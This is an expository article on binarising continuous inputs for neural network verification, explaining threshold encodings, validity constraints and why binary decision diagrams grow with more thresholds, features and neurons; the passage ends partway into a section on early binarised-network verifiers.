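# Binarising continuous inputs in neural network verification, and why the logical encodings grow

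## Thresholds, indicators and decision diagrams

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in some region, or finding an input there on which it fails. Testing alone cannot give such a proof, because a region of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points. A common requirement is local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input, such as a photograph it classifies correctly, if changing each of the input's numbers by at most ε, the perturbation bound, never changes the predicted class. A network's verifiable accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and that a verifier proves stable under this bound.

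In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the format in which competing tools receive such problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The property is specified by describing a counterexample, which is an input in the permitted region that produces a wrong output. A tool proves the property by showing that no input fits this description and refutes it by finding one that does. If the tool runs out of time, the property is neither proved nor refuted.

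Some neural network verifiers reason about real numbers directly. Others use methods developed for checking digital circuits, which work in Boolean logic, where every variable is either true or false. Feature binarisation makes these methods usable on networks with continuous inputs, such as income or pixel brightness, by replacing each input with one or more true/false variables called indicators. Each indicator records whether the input reaches a particular threshold. More thresholds preserve more information about the input, but each adds a variable to the formula or diagram that represents the network, and in bad cases the size of a diagram grows exponentially with the number of variables.

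### Why logic tools need true/false inputs

A Boolean formula joins true/false variables with "and", "or" and "not". A SAT solver finds an assignment of true and false that makes the formula true, or proves that there is none. The usual way to verify a network with a solver is to write a formula that is true exactly when the network violates the property. If the solver finds the formula unsatisfiable, the property holds. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) use this method in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*. A true/false variable can't hold an age of 47.3 years, and neither can a node in a decision diagram, which has only two branches. Both formulas and diagrams can represent any finite set of values by using several true/false variables to encode each value as a binary number, as Bryant (1992) explains in *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*.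 A continuous feature therefore has to be reduced to a finite set of values first.

Binarising the inputs also removes one source of rounding error. In verification over real numbers, two programs can compute slightly different outputs from the same input, so Ladner and colleagues needed a separate category for counterexamples that meet the output conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001. The inputs in a true/false counterexample need no rounding, though the weighted sums inside the network must still be encoded exactly in the formula.

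### Cutting age at 30, 45 and 60

Suppose a network receives a person's age, and its designer picks the thresholds 30, 45 and 60. These divide age into four levels, each including its lower end. In general, k thresholds give k + 1 levels. Here are the four levels in three codes, with the number of Boolean variables each code needs.

| Level | Thermometer | One-hot | Ordinary binary |
|---|---|---|---|
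| under 30 | 000 | 1000 | 00 |
| 30 to 45 | 100 | 0100 | 01 |
| 45 to 60 | 110 | 0010 | 10 |
| 60 and over | 111 | 0001 | 11 |
| Variables for k thresholds | k | k + 1 | log₂(k + 1), rounded up |

A person aged 50 has reached the thresholds 30 and 45 but not 60, so the thermometer encoding of their age is 110. Thermometer encoding has one indicator per threshold, and a valid code is always a run of ones followed by zeros. One-hot encoding has one variable per level, exactly one of which is true. Ordinary binary code numbers the levels from zero, so this person's level is 2, written as 10. The codes differ little in length here, but a pixel with 256 brightness levels takes 255 variables in thermometer encoding, 256 in one-hot and 8 in binary.

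The short code has a drawback, which is that its bits do not follow the order of the levels. Moving up one level from 30–45 changes both bits (01 to 10), while jumping two levels from under 30 to 45–60 changes only one (00 to 10). In thermometer encoding the number of differing bits equals the number of thresholds between two values. The designers of the image-reasoning system in *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) chose it for that reason, since their training method estimates the influence of an input by flipping single bits. In one-hot encoding any two levels differ in exactly two bits, however far apart they lie. (The codes also differ in how well explanations of a decision survive the translation back into levels.)

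A change to the input can affect the network only if it crosses a threshold. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) bases a measure of robustness on this fact. For the person of 50, a perturbation bound of 4 years covers the ages 46 to 54, which all have the code 110, so there is nothing to check. A bound of 8 years covers 42 to 58 and crosses the threshold at 45. The first indicator stays true, the last stays false, and the middle one may take either value, so the infinitely many ages in this range reduce to two cases, 100 and 110.

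Three indicators have eight possible settings, however, and only four of them describe an age. The setting 101 would belong to someone who has reached 30 and 60 but not 45. Nothing in the bare formula excludes it, so a solver may return it as a counterexample, and the alarm would be false. The remedy is a validity constraint, a formula that rules out settings that no real input can produce. If a₃₀, a₄₅ and a₆₀ stand for the three indicators, the constraint for thermometer encoding is

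(a₆₀ implies a₄₅) and (a₄₅ implies a₃₀),

so that every higher indicator implies the ones below it. For one-hot encoding the constraint requires at least one of the four variables to be true and forbids every pair from being true together. It excludes 0110, which would put a person in two age levels at once, and 0000, which would put the person in none. Choi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Symbolically Encoding the Behavior of Random Forests*, state both constraints for any number of levels, under the name "prefix encoding" for the thermometer code. Ordinary binary code needs a constraint only when the number of levels is not a power of two. Four levels use up all four codes, whereas five would leave three of the eight codes without a meaning.

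With several features, a cell is one combination of levels, one from each feature, and the network receives the same Boolean input for every point in a cell. Choi and colleagues give the example of a decision tree over two continuous variables, which compares X with 2 and 6 and Y with −7. X has three levels and Y has two, which makes six cells, and the tree's answer is positive in three of them. Binarisation loses nothing in this case because the tree uses only those comparisons. A neural network that takes raw ages and incomes has no such built-in thresholds, so its developers have to train it on the indicators instead, and a proof then applies to the network together with its thresholds. The number of cells also grows quickly, since ten features with three thresholds each need only thirty indicators but have 4¹⁰ cells, or about a million.

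Thresholds can be evenly or unevenly spaced. They are evenly spaced if, for example, a designer rounds pixel brightness to a regular grid. The distance s between neighbouring levels is then called the input quantisation step. If brightness ranges from 0 to 1 and s = 0.25, there are five levels, separated by four thresholds.

### From a neuron to a diagram

Once the inputs are Boolean, a neuron that outputs 0 or 1 is a Boolean function, whatever its weights. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, take as their example a neuron with three inputs that outputs 1 when

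1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

If only A is true, the sum is 1.15 and the output is 1. If C is also true, the sum falls to 0.10 and the output is 0. Four of the eight possible inputs give 1: A alone, B alone, A with B, and all three together. The output is therefore 1 when at least two of the statements "A", "B" and "not C" hold. Such a condition, which requires at least (or at most) b of a set of Boolean variables to be true, is called a cardinality constraint. The inequality A + B − C ≥ 1 defines the same function without the decimal weights.

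An ordered binary decision diagram, or OBDD, represents such a function as a graph. Each inner node tests one variable and has one exit for false and one for true. Every path ends at one of two terminal nodes, 0 or 1, and the variables appear in the same sequence on every path, called the variable order. To evaluate an input, one starts at the top node and follows the exits that match the input.

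With the inputs ordered A, B, C, the neuron's full decision tree has one test of A, two of B and four of C. Two of the tests of C are unnecessary, because the output is always 0 when A and B are both false and always 1 when both are true. The other two tests of C are reached when exactly one of A and B is true. They give the same output for each value of C, so they can be merged into one, which reduces the total from seven tests to four.

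| Node | Tests | If false | If true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | node 2 | node 3 |
| 2 | B | output 0 | node 4 |
| 3 | B | node 4 | output 1 |
| 4 | C | output 1 | output 0 |

Bryant (1986) proved in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* that, for a given variable order, each Boolean function has exactly one reduced diagram, obtained by removing redundant tests and merging equal sub-diagrams as far as possible. Two functions are therefore equal exactly when their reduced diagrams under the same order match. In practice, programs don't start from the full decision tree, because it doubles in size with every variable. They build small diagrams for the parts of a formula and combine them two at a time. Each combination takes time at most proportional to the product of the two diagrams' sizes.

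The neuron's diagram has four tests under any variable order, because A, B and "not C" are interchangeable. For most functions, the order affects the diagram's size. In an example from Bryant's 1992 survey, the diagram for (a₁ and b₁) or (a₂ and b₂) or (a₃ and b₃) has six tests if each a is next to its matching b in the order, and fourteen if all the a's come before all the b's. The second order needs a separate branch for every combination of the a's, so the difference in size grows exponentially with the number of pairs.

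In a sentential decision diagram, or SDD, a single test can involve several variables. The diagram splits the variables into two groups and branches on formulas about the first group, exactly one of which is true for any input. Each formula leads to a smaller diagram over the second group. With A and B in the first group and C in the second, the neuron's SDD has three branches: if both A and B are true the output is 1, if exactly one is true the output is "not C", and if neither is true the output is 0. An OBDD is the special case in which the first group always holds a single variable. *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits* (Darwiche, 2022) reviews the result that for some functions an SDD is exponentially smaller than any OBDD.

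### Questions that a finished diagram makes cheap

Building the diagram takes most of the computation. A program can then check satisfiability immediately, because the reduced diagram of a function that is never true is just the terminal node 0. If the function can be true, the program finds a satisfying input in time proportional to the number of variables.

Counting the satisfying inputs takes time proportional to the number of nodes. A program works upwards from the bottom of the table and computes for each node the share of settings that lead to output 1. For the neuron, this share is one half at node 4. It is one quarter at node 2, the average of 0 and one half, and three quarters at node 3, the average of one half and 1. The share at node 1 is the average of those two, which is one half, or four of the eight inputs. On an SDD, the program multiplies the counts along each branch and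 adds the products, here 1×2 + 2×1 + 1×0 = 4.

For binarised features, such a count includes impossible age encodings such as 101 unless the validity constraint is added. Even with the constraint, it counts cells, so the fifteen years from 45 to 60 get the same weight as all ages above 60. Darwiche describes a weighted count that could correct for this by letting the user assign a weight to each value of each variable.

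A third quantity that is quick to compute from an OBDD is the distance from an input to the nearest input of the other class, measured as the number of variables that have to flip. For the neuron's input with A and B true and C false, this distance is two. From node 4, output 0 is one flip away, since C would have to become true. This input goes straight from node 3 to output 1, so reaching output 0 from node 3 takes two flips, B and then C at node 4. Flipping A instead leads to node 2, from which one more flip is enough. Shi and colleagues use this calculation, which takes time linear in the size of the OBDD. They also prove that the underlying decision problem is coNP-complete for Boolean functions in general, so a fast method that works without a diagram is unlikely to exist.

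In thermometer encoding, the distance, counted in bit flips, is the number of thresholds crossed, provided that the search admits only valid codes. In one-hot encoding, every change of level flips two bits, so the distance does not distinguish a small change of age from a large one.

A SAT solver can also find the distance by searching for an input of the other class within one flip, then two, and so on. Shi and colleagues judge solvers inherently more scalable than diagrams for such questions. Diagrams are worth building for questions that involve counting, such as the average distance over all possible inputs.

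### Binary inputs, binary weights and binary activations

In the literature, "binary" can describe a network's inputs (the numbers that enter it), its weights (the factors by which each unit multiplies what it receives), or its activations (the values that units pass to the next layer). Any of these can be binary while the others are not.

A binarised neural network, or BNN, has weights and activations that take only two values, usually +1 and −1. Hubara, Courbariaux and colleagues (2016) use this definition in *Quantized Neural Networks*, but make an exception for the inputs to the first layer. They did not regard this as a serious problem, because an image has only a few colour channels, so the first layer is usually small and can easily handle 8-bit numbers. The older BinaryConnect method made only the weights binary, as *Threshold-Based Early Stopping of Accumulations in Neural Networks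 with Binary Activation* (2026) recounts. Shi and colleagues instead use binary inputs and activations with real-valued weights. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) does the same under the name "binary neural network", which is easy to confuse with a BNN. The 8-bit first layer remains in use, for instance in *DBNN* (2026), a network that classifies electrical signals from nerve cells.

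| Network | Inputs | Weights | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNN of Hubara and colleagues | 8-bit numbers | binary | binary |
| BinaryConnect | not binary | binary | not binary |
| Shi and colleagues | binary | real | binary |
| *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* | binary | real | binary |
| *DBNN*, first layer | 8-bit numbers | binary | binary |

A verifier needs binary inputs and binary activations to turn a whole network into a Boolean function, because every unit then maps true/false values to a true/false value. The weights can stay real, as in the three-input neuron. Making the weights binary as well reduces each weighted sum to a count. For example, if five inputs and their weights are all +1 or −1, requiring the sum of their products to be at least 1 is a cardinality constraint, since it holds exactly when three or more of the products are +1.

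In a BNN this simplification starts only at the second layer. Hubara and colleagues process an 8-bit input one bit at a time and multiply the results by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128. Each pixel is in ordinary binary code, so its bits have different weights and the first layer's sum is not a plain count. Vorabbi, Maltoni and Santi (2023) report in *Input Layer Binarization with Bit-Plane Encoding* that binarising this layer usually reduces accuracy a lot, which has given designers a practical reason not to do it. Earlier attempts to avoid the loss typically added input channels, which increased the number of operations. Vorabbi and colleagues instead keep the eight bits of each pixel, extract features from each bit separately, and then reweight and merge the results.

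## Why more thresholds mean larger diagrams, 1986 to 2003

With n features and k thresholds on each, thermometer encoding needs nk indicators. A program that treats the indicators as unrelated variables has to allow for 2ⁿᵏ settings, although only (k + 1)ⁿ of them can occur. For ten features with one threshold each, both numbers are 1,024. With three thresholds each, there are about 1.07 billion settings, of which about 1.05 million can occur.

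| Thresholds per feature | Indicators | Settings | Valid cells | Share of settings that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 1,024 | all |
| 3 | 30 | 2³⁰, about 1.1 billion | 2²⁰, about 1 million | 1 in 1,024 |
| 7 | 70 | 2⁷⁰, about 1.2 × 10²¹ | 2³⁰, about 1.1 billion | 1 in 1.1 trillion |

Adding one threshold to each of the ten features always multiplies the number of settings by 1,024. The number of valid cells grows much more slowly, and going from seven thresholds per feature to eight multiplies it by only (9/8)¹⁰, or about 3.2. For a fixed number of features, the number of settings grows exponentially with k, while the number of valid cells grows polynomially.

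Neither number is the size of a diagram, because a diagram merges two partial settings whenever they leave the same function of the remaining variables. The parity function, which is true when an odd number of its variables are true, shows how much this can save. However the first variables are set, only two functions can be left over, one for an even count so far and one for an odd count. Bryant gives the size of its diagram as 2N + 1 nodes for N variables, so parity over 70 indicators needs 141 nodes. For a given variable order, the number of different leftover functions at each step determines the size of the smallest diagram. *A canonical generalization of OBDD* (Capelli, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a broader, tree-shaped kind of diagram. Extra thresholds therefore make the smallest diagram larger only when they increase the number of leftover functions.

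### A staircase for x + y ≥ 1

Take two features x and y between 0 and 1 and the condition x + y ≥ 1. Its boundary is a diagonal line, which thresholds on x and y can only approximate by a staircase. With seven evenly spaced thresholds, t₁ = 1/8 up to t₇ = 7/8, one such staircase is

(x ≥ t₁ and y ≥ t₇) or (x ≥ t₂ and y ≥ t₆) or … or (x ≥ t₇ and y ≥ t₁).

The two thresholds in each bracket add up to 1, so the formula is never true below the line. It is wrong only in the upper halves of the eight cells that the line cuts diagonally. With k thresholds, these halves cover 1/(2(k + 1)) of the unit square, which is a quarter for one threshold and a sixteenth for seven, so a closer fit requires more thresholds.

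Let x₁ to x₇ and y₁ to y₇ be the indicators for these thresholds. The staircase becomes (x₁ and y₇) or (x₂ and y₆) or … or (x₇ and y₁). This is the function Bryant used in 1986 to show the effect of variable order, but with different variable names and seven pairs instead of three.

Bryant explains the effect by imagining a processor that reads the variables one at a time and has to store whatever it will need later. If it reads all the x indicators first, it has to store all seven bits, because each of their 2⁷ = 128 settings leaves a different condition on y. For instance, if only x₂ and x₅ are true, the output will be 1 when y₆ or y₃ is true. In the diagram, the tests of the x indicators form a full binary tree with 127 nodes. Each of the 127 non-empty sets of y indicators then adds one more node, for the condition that at least one indicator in the set is true. With the two terminal nodes,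 the diagram has 256 nodes. For k thresholds it has 2^(k+1), so each added threshold doubles its size.

Only eight of those 128 settings of the x indicators are valid, however. If a diagram may give any output on the invalid settings, it can test the x indicators from x₇ down to x₁ and stop at the first true one, which identifies the level of x. If that indicator is x₇, the output depends only on y₁. If it is x₆, the output depends only on y₂, and so on. If none of the x indicators is true, the output is 0. This diagram has seven nodes that test x, seven that test y and two terminals, for a total of 16 nodes, or 2k + 2 for k thresholds.

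The small diagram and the large one represent different Boolean functions. If x₁, x₇ and y₇ are true and everything else is false, the large diagram gives 1, because x₁ and y₇ form a pair, while the small one stops at x₇, tests y₁, which is false, and gives 0. No real input produces this setting, so the difference is harmless, but a program that counts satisfying inputs still has to add the validity constraint. The diagram with this constraint has 62 nodes for k = 7 when each feature's indicators are tested from the lowest threshold up, and its size grows roughly as k².

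Changing the variable order also removes the exponential growth, without using validity. If the order is x₁, y₇, x₂, y₆ and so on, the processor only has to store each x indicator's value until it reads the partner, and it can stop as soon as both members of a pair are true. The diagram again has 2k + 2 nodes, or 16.

With more than two features, the two remedies no longer have the same effect. Suppose ten features form five pairs, each with its own staircase, and the output is 1 if any pair passes. If all the first features come before all the second features, the processor has to store 35 indicators, which can leave 2³⁵ different leftover functions. Ignoring impossible settings reduces this number to 8⁵ = 32,768, but it still grows exponentially with the number of pairs. Placing each indicator next to its partner gives a diagram with 2 × 35 + 2 = 72 nodes.

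Bryant saw the same contrast in an actual circuit, an arithmetic unit that operates on two binary words. The largest diagram grew in proportion to the word length when the bits of the two words were interleaved, and had 2,897 nodes at 64 bits. The diagrams grew exponentially when one whole word came before the other.

A neuron can represent the same staircase without this problem by testing whether at least eight of the fourteen indicators are true, a cardinality constraint that matches the staircase on all valid codes. A diagram for "at least b of m variables" has b(m − b + 1) tests under every variable order. This gives 56 tests for eight of fourteen, and four for the "two of three" neuron, as found in the previous section. All these versions of the staircase classify the 64 cells identically, but their diagrams range from 16 to 256 nodes.

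### One neuron with real weights

A single neuron cannot compute Bryant's function once the function has two or more pairs. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 exactly when p and q are both 1 or r and s are both 1. The weights of p and q together must reach its threshold, and so must those of r and s, so all four weights add up to at least twice the threshold. But the weights of p and r together must fall short of the threshold, and so must those of q and s, so the same four weights add up to less than twice the threshold, which is a contradiction. *A New Look at BDDs for Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (Abío, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, 2014) uses an equivalent example to show that weighted sums with a threshold are a rather restricted class of functions.

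This restriction bounds the size of a neuron's diagram. Chan and Darwiche (2003) derived the bound for naive Bayes classifiers in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*. Such a classifier starts from a score, adds a weight for each observed attribute and compares the total with a threshold, so its decision has the same form as a neuron's.

After a program fixes the first i of a neuron's n true/false inputs, it has to compare the weighted sum of the other n − i inputs with a new threshold, which is the original threshold minus the known part of the sum. Different settings of the first i inputs can change only this new threshold. The remaining inputs have 2^(n−i) settings, so their weighted sum takes at most 2^(n−i) values. Moving the threshold changes the function of the remaining inputs only when it passes one of these values, so at most 2^(n−i) + 1 functions are possible. The first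 i inputs have 2^i settings, so there are also at most 2^i functions, and the smaller of the two limits applies.

For n = 10, the limits for successive layers are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 17, 9, 5, 3 and 2, where the last layer consists of the two terminals. They add up to 99 nodes, compared with 1,024 possible inputs. The first limit doubles with each layer while the second halves, so they meet in the middle, at about 2^(n/2). The whole diagram therefore has at most a constant times 2^(n/2) nodes, written O(2^(n/2)). This growth is still exponential, but with half the exponent of a full tree.

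Chan and Darwiche tested how close real diagrams come to this limit, using 100 classifiers with random weights for each n.

| True/false attributes | Limit on nodes | Average, random order | Average, least influential attribute first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 64 | 51 |
| 20 | 3,080 | 2,032 | 1,531 |
| 30 | 98,317 | 66,160 | 50,100 |

The diagrams had between half and two thirds as many nodes as the limit allows. From 20 to 30 attributes, their size grew about 33-fold, very close to the factor of 2⁵ (32) that the formula gives. Diagrams for random real weights therefore do grow exponentially, as the limit does. A better variable order removed about a quarter of the nodes but did not slow the growth.

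The derivation also covers features with more than two levels, and Chan and Darwiche state their theorem in that general form. A neuron that reads thermometer codes has one weight per indicator, so a feature with k thresholds contributes one of k + 1 totals. If the weights on "age at least 30", "at least 45" and "at least 60" are 0.4, 1.1 and −0.3, the four age levels contribute 0, 0.4, 1.5 and 1.2. After i features there are at most (k + 1)^i settings and at most (k + 1)^(n−i) + 1 leftover functions. The widest layer is again in the middle, with about (k + 1)^(n/2) nodes.

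For ten features, the limit on this layer is 2⁵ = 32 nodes with one threshold per feature and 8⁵ = 32,768 with seven. If a program treats the seventy indicators as independent inputs, the limit becomes 2³⁵, or about 34 billion. Counting only valid combinations of indicators lowers the limit by a factor of about a million.

The smaller figure assumes nodes with eight exits, one per level. A Boolean diagram can replace each node with a chain of seven true/false tests, as in the staircase, if the indicators of each feature stay together in the variable order. Across all layers, the diagram has at most about 42,000 eight-way nodes, or 295,000 true/false tests. A diagram of this size fits easily in a computer's memory, but it represents only one neuron.

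On real data the diagrams can be much smaller than the limit. Chan and Darwiche learned a classifier from breast cancer records with nine attributes of about ten values each, comparable to nine features with nine thresholds each. The limit was 21,117 nodes, and the best order they tried gave 4,405. For a mushroom data set with 22 attributes and about 10¹⁴ possible inputs, the limit was around 100 million nodes and the best diagram had 43,638. They attributed such reductions to probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 in the learned classifiers. An attribute value with such a probability can settle the classification regardless of the other attributes.

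### One neuron with integer weights

The number of leftover functions falls further when the weights are small integers. The leftover threshold is then also an integer, and different settings of the first inputs often give the same value. Shi and colleagues define W as the absolute value of the threshold plus the absolute values of all the weights. The leftover threshold can take at most about 2W relevant values. With one layer for each of the n inputs, the diagram has O(nW) nodes. For the neuron A + B − C ≥ 1, for example, W is 1 + 3 = 4 and nW is 12, while the diagram has four tests.

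Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when at least five of its ten true/false inputs are true. All weights are 1, so W = 5 + 10 = 15 and nW = 150. Now suppose each input is a feature with seven thresholds, and each threshold reached adds one seventh to the sum. Multiplying the inequality by seven makes the weights integers again, so the neuron outputs 1 when at least 35 of the 70 threshold indicators are true. This gives W = 35 + 70 = 105 and nW = 70 × 105 = 7,350.

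The limit has grown by a factor of k² = 49, with one factor of k coming from the number of variables and the other from W. The actual diagrams grow almost as fast. By the formula for cardinality constraints, "at least 5 of 10" has 5 × 6 = 30 tests and "at least 35 of 70" has 35 × 36 = 1,260, or 42 times as many. This quadratic growth is manageable, since even 255 thresholds per feature, enough for 256 brightness levels, lead to about 1.6 million tests for this neuron.

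The condition that the weights be small matters because W grows about tenfold with each digit of precision kept when a program turns decimal weights into integers, which it can do by multiplying them by a power of ten and dropping the remaining digits. Shi and colleagues tried this with single neurons that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones in black-and-white images of 256 pixels. The neurons classified about 97.8 per cent of the test images correctly with one digit of precision and 98.6 per cent with two. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. Rounding the weights was worthwhile here, although the diagram then describes the rounded neuron, not the original.

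Large weights do not always mean a large diagram, since the diagram depends only on the function. Abío and colleagues compare two constraints:

3A + 2B + 4C ≤ 5 and 30,001A + 19,999B + 39,998C ≤ 50,007.

W is 14 for the first and 140,005 for the second. Yet both are true unless C is true together with A or B, so they share one diagram with three tests.

### Joining neurons

A network's output depends on many neurons at once, so the limits for single neurons do not apply to it. Suppose a network has h hidden neurons, all reading the same ten features with eight levels each, and an output neuron that reads their results. After the first i features are fixed, the remaining function depends on the remaining thresholds of all h hidden neurons. Each hidden neuron has at most 8^(10−i) + 1 possible remaining functions, so the network has at most (8^(10−i) + 1)^h. The other limit, 8^i, stays the same.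 The next table gives the resulting limit on the widest layer.

| Hidden neurons | Limit on the widest layer | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,768 | after 5 features |
| 2 | 263,169 | after 7 features |
| 3 | 2,097,152 | after 7 features |
| 4 or more | 16,777,216 | after 8 features |

With four hidden neurons, the limit reaches 8⁸, the number of settings of the first eight features. It cannot rise further, because it holds for every function of ten such features. The structure of a single neuron guarantees a much smaller diagram, but with four neurons this guarantee is gone. The O(nW) limit also weakens as hidden neurons are added, because a diagram has to distinguish the partial sums of all of them. Up to 2W values for one neuron become up to (2W)^h combinations for h neurons.

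The loss also shows when programs join diagrams two at a time. Bryant gives an example in which the size of the result is half the product of the two original sizes. Suppose one staircase depends on x and y and another on u and v, each input has seven thresholds, and all indicators of x and u come before those of y and v. Each staircase's diagram has 256 nodes. The diagram for "either staircase is true" has 256 × 256 / 2 = 32,768 nodes, and joining a third such staircase raises the number to about 4.2 million.

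Capelli and colleagues summarise the known theoretical results on such sequences. For both OBDDs and SDDs, joining two diagrams with "and" takes polynomial time, but joining a whole list can take more than polynomial time. This result doesn't depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP. If a program keeps SDDs in their unique standard form, even joining two can produce a result exponentially larger than either.

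Programs usually shrink the diagram after every join. This helps as long as the intermediate functions are simple, but the largest intermediate diagram determines the running time, even if the final one is small. Processing the neurons in a different order can therefore change how long it takes to compile a network, even when the final diagram stays the same.

*Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) proves that any Boolean formula in clause form, an "and" of clauses each of which is an "or", can be converted into a binarised network whose size is proportional to the formula's. A single neuron can represent each clause. For example, "A or not B or C" is the same condition as A − B + C ≥ 0. Another neuron then checks that all clauses are true. Deciding whether such a network ever outputs 1 is therefore NP-complete, as hard as Boolean satisfiability.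 Since the answer can be read immediately from a finished OBDD, a method that built diagrams for all such networks in polynomial time would prove P = NP. Shi and colleagues still compiled small trained networks, which suggests that trained weights often produce far simpler functions than the worst case.

### Growth from the code, the order and the function

Exponential growth in the number of thresholds always comes from treating the indicators as independent. With n features and k thresholds per feature, a tree that tests the features one after another, and stops testing a feature once its level is known, has one leaf for each of the (k + 1)ⁿ cells and therefore (k + 1)ⁿ − 1 tests. For fixed n, this is polynomial in k for any function. If a diagram for a fixed set of features doubles with each new threshold, using the validity constraint or changing the encoding fixes the problem.

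The code also affects slower kinds of growth. *OBDD-Based Representation of Interval Graphs* (2013) cites a result by Woelfel on weighted sums of whole numbers in ordinary binary code. For m numbers of d bits each, with weights of absolute value at most w, an OBDD for "the sum reaches a threshold" has size O(m²wd). With ten features and weights of 1, m²wd is 300 for eight levels and 800 for 256 levels. For the thermometer version of the same neuron, nW is 7,350 for eight levels and about 9.8 million for 256. These figures leave out constant factors, but m²wd grows in proportion to the number of bits, while nW grows roughly with the square of the number of thresholds.

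The short code achieves this only under two conditions. First, the diagram has to test the bits in order of significance, for example the lowest bits of all features first, so that it only has to keep a small carry, as in addition by hand. Second, each feature's contribution has to be proportional to its level number. The neuron in the age example does not meet the second condition, because its contributions rise from 0 to 1.5 and then fall to 1.2.

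A diagram may grow exponentially with the number of features because of a poor variable order, as with the five pairs of staircases. Trying every order is infeasible, because ten features have 3.6 million orders and seventy separate indicators have about 10¹⁰⁰. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* raises this objection to Chan and Darwiche's method, which takes the order as given, and instead offers a size limit based on the neuron's margin. The objection has limited force for single classifiers, since Chan and Darwiche found that on real data the worst order they tried gave a diagram at most about twice as large as the best.

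For functions that combine several neurons, the variable order can change the diagram's size exponentially, and Bryant reports that finding the best order is coNP-complete. In practice, programs use rules of thumb to search for a good order. *Learning to Order BDD Variables in Verification* (2011) describes how verification tools for hardware and software also change the order during the computation when the diagrams exceed a set size.

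For some functions, such as multiplication, no order helps. Bryant proved that, whatever the order, at least one output bit of a multiplier needs a diagram that grows exponentially with the word length. The proven minimum was only 256 nodes for 64-bit words, but actual diagrams are far larger. Bryant later reported 40,563,945 nodes for all outputs of a 16-bit multiplier together, and the number grew 2.86-fold with each additional bit.

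An example closer to binarised features is the condition that n features, each with n levels, all take different levels. In one-hot encoding, the indicators form a square grid with a row for each feature and a column for each level, and the condition is that every row and every column contains exactly one true indicator. The requirement on the rows is the validity constraint. The requirement on any single row or column has a diagram with only 2n − 1 tests, and two neurons with weights of 1 can check it, one for "at least one" and one for "at most one".

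A diagram that checks all the requirements together, feature by feature, has to distinguish which set of levels the earlier features have used. There are 252 such sets after five of ten features, and 184,756 after ten of twenty. *A Lower Bound on DNNF Encodings of Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (de Colnet, 2021) proves that the diagram for the combined requirements grows exponentially in every variable order. The result extends to DNNF circuits, a class that includes both OBDDs and SDDs, so switching from one to the other does not avoid this growth.

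Even a single neuron can be this hard if its weights are large enough. Hosaka, Takenaga and Yajima proved in 1994 that some threshold functions have exponential OBDDs in every order, a result that Abío and colleagues brought to the attention of researchers on SAT encodings two decades later. De Colnet extended it to DNNF circuits with a neuron that reads the same kind of grid. In the 2 × 2 case the neuron outputs 1 when

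5A + 9B + 6C + 10D ≥ 15,

where A and B form the first row and C and D the second. In binary, the weights are 0101, 1001, 0110 and 1010. Each has one digit that marks its row and one that marks its column, so choosing one input from each row and each column gives 1111, which is exactly 15. In an n × n grid, the diagram has to recognise all such choices, and its size grows exponentially with n, the square root of the number of inputs. Each weight is the sum of a row part (here 1 or 2) and a column part (4 or 8). The row part doubles from one row to the next and the column part from one column to the next, so W is exponential too and the O(nW) limit offers no protection. A neuron whose weights are all +1 or −1 can never behave like this, since its diagram grows at most with the square of the number of inputs.

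A single hard neuron is less of a problem for SAT solvers, because a formula may contain helper variables. Abío and colleagues split each weight into powers of two, so that 5A becomes 4A′ + A″, and prove that the diagram for the split constraint has polynomial size. The formula built from this diagram uses A in place of both copies. The encoding has size O(n³ log w), where w is the largest weight, so doubling every weight adds little to it.

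## Networks that see one bit per input, 2017 to 2020

The first exact verifiers of binarised networks limited the number of indicators by using only one threshold per input. A network with n inputs then has n indicators, and all 2ⁿ settings are valid, so the formula needs no validity constraint. Two groups developed this design independently in autumn 2017. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, focused on encoding a single neuron compactly. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, looked for computations that neurons in the same layer could share.

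### A threshold in front of the network

A BNN of the usual kind reads 8-bit pixels in its first layer, so both groups had to binarise the images. Narodytska and colleagues put two extra layers in front of their networks for grey images. One is batch normalisation, which rescales a pixel value x to α(x − μ)/σ + γ. Here μ and σ are the pixel's mean and standard deviation in the training data, and training adjusts α and γ together with the network's weights. The other layer outputs +1 if the result is at least 0, and −1 otherwise. When α is positive, the two layers together compare x with the threshold

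μ − γσ/α.

For a pixel with μ = 60, σ = 90, α = 1 and γ = −0.5, the threshold is 105. Each pixel can have its own threshold, learned in training rather than chosen by a designer. The extra layers lowered accuracy by less than one per cent. The networks correctly classified 95.7 per cent of the test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They also correctly classified 71 per cent of rotated digits and 70 per cent of digits printed over a patch of a photograph.

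Cheng and colleagues converted the grey values of MNIST images to +1 and −1 before training, so their network received one bit for each of the 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 inputs. For German traffic signs they used three Boolean variables per pixel and 2,352 inputs, but they do not specify whether the three variables stand for colours or levels of brightness.

### From a neuron to a counter

A neuron whose inputs and weights are all +1 or −1 computes a cardinality constraint. With n inputs, the weighted sum reaches a threshold C exactly when at least (n + C)/2 of the inputs match their weights.

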